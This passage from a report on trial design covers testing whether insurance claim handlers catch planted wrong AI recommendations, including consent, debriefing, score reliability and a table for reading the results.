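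Putting wrong advice on a live claim is riskier. The company could show the correct recommendation immediately afterwards, as airports show the bag without the fake weapon, but the wrong one might already have influenced the handler's judgment. Buser and colleagues also note that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no projection is present. Occasional covert tests with real items help to prevent this, and an insurer could audit live decisions for the same reason.

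Handlers should agree in advance to receive test claims at unpredictable times over a fixed period. All 14 radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had given written consent, and none reported recognising an inserted mammogram, so consent need not ruin the test. It may still affect the results. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who know they are being observed shift their decision criterion to avoid mistakes. Every arm should receive the same notice, and the researchers should treat the results as describing people who know that tests occur.

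The trial also affects customers, because it changes how handlers decide their claims. An ethics board should review the trial, and the company should stop it early if an audit finds that real mistakes have increased. The students in the study by Faas and colleagues learned at the start that tutors would read their conversations without names attached, and they could opt out.

The timing of the debriefing affects the results. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. This kept anyone from acting on an invented patient. If a trial of two designs did the same, handlers in the arm that caught more errors would also get more reminders that errors existed, which could widen the gap between the arms. The researchers could avoid this by telling every handler at the end of each week how many test claims there had been,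 and explaining the individual mistakes after the trial.

Managers should not see individual scores. European rules require extra training for airport screeners whose detection rate on planted images falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 planted images for a score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula, which fitted their data well, gives the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

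new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a tenth as many images, k is 0.1 and the reliability is about 0.19. Ten planted errors per handler are enough to compare two large groups, but if a manager used them to rank staff, the ranking would mostly reflect luck. Handlers who feared for their jobs would also have a reason to reject anything doubtful, and the trial would then measure their caution instead of the design's effect.

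### Reading the results

The first five rows of this table compare judgment-first with the ordinary display. The other rows use the additional arms or the workplace data.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fewer wrong recommendations accepted, loss of right ones within the margin | The design works by the standard set in advance |
| Fewer wrong ones accepted, loss of right ones clearly beyond the margin | Handlers reject more of everything, which is worthwhile only if missed errors are far more harmful |
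| Fewer wrong ones accepted, but the interval for right ones crosses the margin | Undecided, because the trial was too small to rule out a serious loss |
| No clear change in either, with narrow intervals | The design has little effect and costs time |
| More wrong and more right ones accepted | Handlers defer more to the AI than before |
| Judgment-first and matched delay catch equally many errors, with narrow intervals | Extra time explains the benefit, so a pause would do |
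| Both hypotheses hold, but people working alone make fewer errors where the AI is wrong | The design removes only part of the harm that wrong advice does |
| Both hypotheses hold, but the AI alone is more accurate | The design improves human review without making it better than automation, unless the errors that people catch are the costly ones |
| Handlers catch more planted errors but no more of the AI's own | They have learned to recognise the tests |
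| The benefit is clear in the first weeks and gone by the third month | The design depends on novelty, and a short experiment would have overstated its value |
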